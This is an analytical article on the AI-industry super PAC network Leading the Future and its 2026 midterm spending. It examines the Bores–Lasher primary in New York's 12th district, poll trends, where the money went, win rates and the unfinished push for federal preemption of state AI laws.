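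Lasher won 41,940 votes (38.9%) and Bores 37,637 (34.9%). Schlossberg came third with 10.9%, followed by Nina Schwalbe, a public health specialist, with 7.2%, and Conway with 6.1%. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. The $8.2 million of hostile advertising could easily have decided a race that close. NOTUS counted the result as one of the network's first victories in a competitive election, and City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) listed OpenAI among the night's winners.

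Bores's allies drew the opposite conclusion. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved. He argued that the backlash against its campaign had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress.

Polls give this some support, though less than Calvin suggested. The table compares several of them with the result, in per cent.

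| Pollster | Dates (2026) | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman | 4–9 February | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 |
| GQR | 25 February–2 March | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 |
| Hart Research | 9–13 March | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 |
| Hart Research | 6–9 May | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| GQR | 12–14 May | 26 | 23 | 14 | 17 |
| Emerson College | 16–17 May | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| Primary result | 23 June | 35 | 39 | 11 | 6 |

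Bores was at 9% in a poll taken eleven weeks after the network named him as a target, so being targeted had not yet won him many voters. He then rose quickly, but so did Lasher, whom the network never attacked. Bores gained 15 points and Lasher 12 between GQR's two polls, while Lasher gained more than Bores in Hart's. A backlash against the network can't explain Lasher's rise. Much of both candidates' gains more likely came from voters moving away from the candidate with the famous name as they learned about the two assemblymen.

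These are small polls with margins of error of four or five points, and most came from Democratic firms. Two polls taken in the same week in late February put Bores at 11% and 20%, so the trend within one firm's polls is more informative than any single figure.

The last five weeks also suggest that the attack didn't crush him. Bores gained 15 points and Lasher 17 between Emerson's poll and the vote, even though Think Big was still spending heavily against Bores. He might have gained more without the attack, but his supporters' spending was also rising steeply, and no poll can separate the two effects. The clearest sign of a backlash is the $19 million, part of which would not have been spent on the race if the network had ignored him.

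A third explanation is local politics. Nadler endorsed Lasher on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, and Hochul and Bloomberg also backed him. Lasher inherited Nadler's base on the Upper West Side, which had been strong enough in 2022 for Nadler to beat Carolyn Maloney, the congresswoman from the Upper East Side. Lasher won the West Side comfortably and did unexpectedly well on the East Side, Bores's home ground. Bores was strongest in younger neighbourhoods such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

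The crowded field makes any conclusion less certain. About 28,000 people voted for someone other than the top two, more than six times Lasher's margin, and the primary had no runoff to show which of the two they would have preferred. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had been expected to win, but the May polls showed the two men nearly tied.

Local politics probably did more than the network to decide the race. Lasher had the retiring congressman's support, the stronger geographical base and a donor who outspent Think Big. The attack may still have lost Bores the last two points, but it also gave him a national profile and a much larger advertising budget, and he might never have come so close without them.

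### Lasher's views and the network's reaction

The network gained little on AI policy from having Lasher as the candidate instead of Bores. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. When *The New Yorker* interviewed Bores during the campaign, he could not name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed. Before the vote, Brad Carson of Public First said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his own side would win either way.

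In his victory speech, Lasher spoke about protecting children, jobs and the environment, and told the "two big AI companies" that had taken a strong interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He won the safely Democratic seat in November.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had hoped to be able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. When he conceded, Bores said he hadn't entered the race "to make a point about AI" and that powerful people had decided to make an example of him.

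The network's response to Bores's defeat was subdued. Vlasto told Axios only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it hadn't caused the result. The network may equally have seen little to celebrate because it had spent $8.2 million on the race and the winner was another sponsor of the RAISE Act.

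## What did its money achieve in the rest of the country?

Outside New York's 12th district, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in seats their party was likely to hold. The most it spent on a contested general election was about $5 million for Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the federal law the network was formed to promote.

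### Where the $37.6 million went

The network's super PACs made $37.6 million of independent expenditures in 50 races, according to the federal filings compiled by Citation Needed.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | 50% |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | 28% |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | 22% |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | 0% |

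Bores was in effect the only candidate the network opposed. It spent $8.2 million against him, which matches its total opposition spending to the nearest $100,000, so it spent at most about $100,000 against anyone else. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major aim of the spending was to warn other candidates, and one target may have been enough to do that.

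More than a third of the money went to the Bores and Graham races. The other 48 races received an average of about $500,000, a useful sum in a House primary but a small one in a contested general election.

Published totals differ here too. Three days after the vote, Gage put spending by all pro-industry super PACs at $27.9 million, almost $10 million less than Citation Needed's figure for this network alone. By the higher figure, Leading the Future spent more on federal races than Public First's two super PACs, which spent about $26 million.

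The $37.6 million excludes spending by other companies and groups with similar aims. Meta has its own super PACs, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which work mainly on state elections. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on such races. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan and $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine, and both lost their Senate races, as White reported.

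### How it chose races

The network concentrated on primaries. Stan's summary of WIRED's reporting puts its general election spending at about $10 million, which leaves nearly three quarters of its money for primaries and runoffs. In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress. Primaries also have lower turnout and candidates with less money, so half a million dollars has more effect.

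It also preferred candidates who had served in Congress. The five Democrats it spent the most on were all current or former members: Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois, Ben McAdams in Utah, and Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle in New York. It spent $1.2 million on Julia Letlow, a Louisiana congresswoman running for the Senate, more than on any other Republican except Graham.

| Candidate | Seat | Network's spending | Type of contest | Result |
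|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas, 10th District | about $372,000 on one advert | open primary, strongly Republican seat | won nomination |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois, 8th District | $1.1 million | open primary, Democratic-leaning seat | won nomination |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois, 2nd District | $1.4 million | open primary, safe Democratic seat | lost primary |
| Ritchie Torres (D) | New York, 15th District | $1.1 million | sitting member, safe Democratic seat | won both votes |
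| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000, in her primary | contested seat in November | won nomination, lost in November |

In Texas, American Mission's advert for Gober promoted him as a "Trump conservative" who knew how to win a fight. It did not mention AI, and came closest with a reference to his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

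Illinois had an unusual number of open seats in March. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups ran television adverts and sent fliers there that promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies, and only occasionally mentioned their own industries. Bean won, but Jackson, who received more of the network's money, lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner. QOSHE's *Tech super PACs spend a lot, win less* (2026), reprinted from The Hill, called the network's Illinois results mixed.

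Forecasters rated Torres's seat "Solid D" in the general election, their safest category for a Democrat. AI and crypto super PACs together spent $2.83 million supporting him in the primary and only $5,000 more before November, according to filings White collected in *Election results*. The network's $1.1 million may have helped him against primary challengers, but it didn't affect which party held the seat.

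Because the adverts so seldom mentioned AI, these victories are weak evidence of public support for the network's policies.

### Florida and the states

The network also spent on state politics, which the FEC's figures do not cover. It funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). The $3 million that the lead PAC sent to American Mission Florida in early 2026 was probably part of this effort.

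Florida mattered because its Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed federal preemption and had pressed for state AI rules even though Trump wanted a single national standard. A governor can sign or veto the state laws that the network wants Congress to override, so a friendly one would be useful until Congress acted.

### The general election

By the autumn Leading the Future was being much more careful, and its general election money was going mostly to safe seats. Sledge compared the spending of Leading the Future and Public First with independent race ratings and found that, by late October, only 5% of their combined spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, including $21.3 million into the fight over Bores.

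The network's main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. Citation Needed reports that it spent $5.2 million on Graham. Counts published in the two days after the vote were lower, at $4.1 million and $4.8 million, probably because the last filings had not yet come in. Some of the money helped Graham in the primary runoff, and that part must have been substantial, or the network could not have spent most of its $10 million on safe seats.

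Leading the Future's $5 million was not enough to save Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews, the first Democrat to win a Senate race in South Carolina since 1998. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline", and that attack may have contributed to the result. But Republicans also lost Senate races that night in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where Leading the Future wasn't a major spender, so the national swing could have beaten Graham even if data centres hadn't been an issue.

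Building the Future, the network's committee for candidates who favour data centres, spent $2.5 million in the final weeks. All of it seems to have supported Republicans, because its spending and American Mission's add up to the $18.8 million the network spent supporting Republicans. The timing was poor because, according to Stan, voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms.

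### How much did data centres matter?

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress.

Polls suggest a smaller effect. In a national *New York Times*/Siena poll in October, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) contrasts these figures with the behaviour of the campaigns, which had more at stake than pollsters. In almost half of the key battleground races, the House Democrats' campaign committee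 mentioned AI or data centres in the messages it published for its allies. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centres.

These findings are compatible because few people choose a candidate over AI, but they can associate data centres with things they do vote on, such as electricity bills and jobs. Democrats attacked Republicans for supporting $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers, which is as much an argument about money as about technology. Hashim and colleagues concluded that AI played a "small but meaningful role". In a ballot measure, people vote on the data centre alone, so 40 defeats out of 41 are good evidence of what voters think of data centres, but not of how many votes the subject moved in a Senate race.

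Even a small effect was a problem for a network that wanted to be feared, because an opponent could now attack a candidate for having its support, as Andrews did.

### Why a win rate misleads

A group that spends in many races can achieve a high win rate by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway, as Fairshake's 2026 results show. Its spokesman claimed victories in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, split the races by how uncertain their outcomes had been.

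| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Contested | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 | 92 | 91% |

White's total differs from Fairshake's by one race, which doesn't affect the point. If Fairshake had lost all 18 contested races, it would still have won 80% of the total. If it had picked candidates by coin toss in those 18, it could have expected to win nine, for an overall rate of 90%. It actually won one more race than that.

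Counting races equally also hides where the money went. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed losing candidates. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won. That defeat has the same weight in the win rate as a $50,000 gift to a congressman with no serious opponent.

A similar split is possible for Leading the Future in seven contested races where the spending and results are known. The network got what it wanted in four. It opposed Bores, who lost, and supported Bean, Gober and the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won the elections in which it backed them. It failed with Graham and Jackson, and Buckhout won her primary but lost in November. That is a success rate of 57%, almost the same as Fairshake's.

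About $10 million of the $17 million spent on these seven races went to the side that won, but if the Bores race is excluded, roughly 80% of the money went to candidates who lost. These figures are only a rough guide, because the seven races account for less than half of the network's spending and journalists wrote about them partly because they were dramatic. If the network had won all of its other 43 races, it could advertise a 94% win rate with the same record in these seven.

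Supporting safe candidates can still make sense. White calls it a "back the winners" strategy and thinks the aim is partly to buy or reward loyalty. A member of Congress from a safe seat may stay for decades, and $500,000 is cheap if it gets the member to listen to the network on every AI bill in that time. But then the evidence of success would be the member's votes on those bills, not the election result.

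### What adverts can change

Research on persuasion supports the network's preference for primaries. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments, which compared the choices of randomly selected voters whom a campaign had contacted with those of voters it had left alone. Their best estimate of the average effect of contact on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

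The likely reason is that most voters already know which party they prefer, and the ballot lists each candidate's party. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, so party doesn't help voters choose and new information can matter more. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measure campaigns. They also found that contact long before a general election could change opinions, but that the effect faded before election day.

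Most of those experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and post, while Leading the Future relied heavily on adverts. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments in which people watched adverts, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign. The average effect on vote choice was below one percentage point, and it varied little with the message or the audience. John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) studied television advertising and election results over almost two decades and found that adverts had much larger effects in races further down the ballot than in presidential ones, presumably because voters know less about the candidates.

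Crypto's results in 2026 fit this pattern. Its super PACs put $48.5 million into contested primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that, or 64%, backed winners. In contested general elections, Fairshake lost three races out of four. The swing to the Democrats could explain the November losses equally well, since all three losing candidates it backed were Republicans. Crypto also lost some primaries, including the Democratic Senate primary in Illinois, where $10.3 million of its money failed to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the nomination.

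This makes $1.1 million for Bean a more promising investment for Leading the Future than $5.2 million for Graham. By the time Graham faced Andrews, most South Carolina voters could go by party label, so another week of adverts could change few minds.

### The industry's account, and Altman's

Leading the Future presented its spending as support for a national framework and did not claim credit for Bores's defeat. Before the midterms, industry-backed groups argued that voters didn't dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that AI safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. The argument about credit has some merit, because Public First's results closely followed the national swing. If dislike of AI didn't change votes, that would also explain why the network so rarely mentioned AI in its adverts.

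Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, he said that pouring money into politics would not make the public feel better about AI and that many people in the industry would not listen to criticism. He had stopped giving to candidates himself.

Altman was judging the money by its effect on public opinion, which was never Leading the Future's main aim. The network could fail to win over the public and still get its law through Congress. But he made the comment three weeks before the vote, as head of the company whose president had supplied a third of the network's federal money.

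### Federal preemption

Build American AI campaigned directly on legislation. It advertised for preemption and organised supporters to make the cause look broadly popular. Its campaigns were openly about AI, unlike the super PACs' election adverts.

In July 2025, a month before the network launched, the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill at the end of that year, but failed. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the network still needed Congress to pass preemption.

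In November 2026, after fifteen months and $37.6 million, Leading the Future was still asking for a federal law that would displace state AI laws. No such law was in place, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The midterms made the network's version of a federal AI law harder to pass. Nearly two thirds of the money the network spent supporting candidates had gone to Republicans, who were about to lose control of Congress. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said before the vote that his party would summon the heads of AI companies to hearings if it won the House. The network has Democratic allies, and a Democratic majority could pass its own federal AI law. That law would probably require more of AI companies than the one Leading the Future wanted, and Trump could veto it.

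### What is left

The network ended the cycle with just over $20 million, according to Stan, down from the $31 million that Axios reported in July. Outside donors had given its federal committees about $76 million. The committees spent $37.6 million of that on independent expenditures, and known transfers to Build American AI and American Mission Florida totaled another $8 million. Subtracting those sums and the remaining cash leaves roughly $10 million for everything else, such as staff, issue advertising and any later transfers.

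Leading the Future says it will keep supporting candidates who favour a national framework. Its remaining $20 million would cover about 40 races at its average spending of $500,000 per race, but another contest like the one over Bores would leave little for anything else. The Brockmans no longer plan to give, so any further funding on the scale of 2025 would have to come from Andreessen and Horowitz or from new donors.
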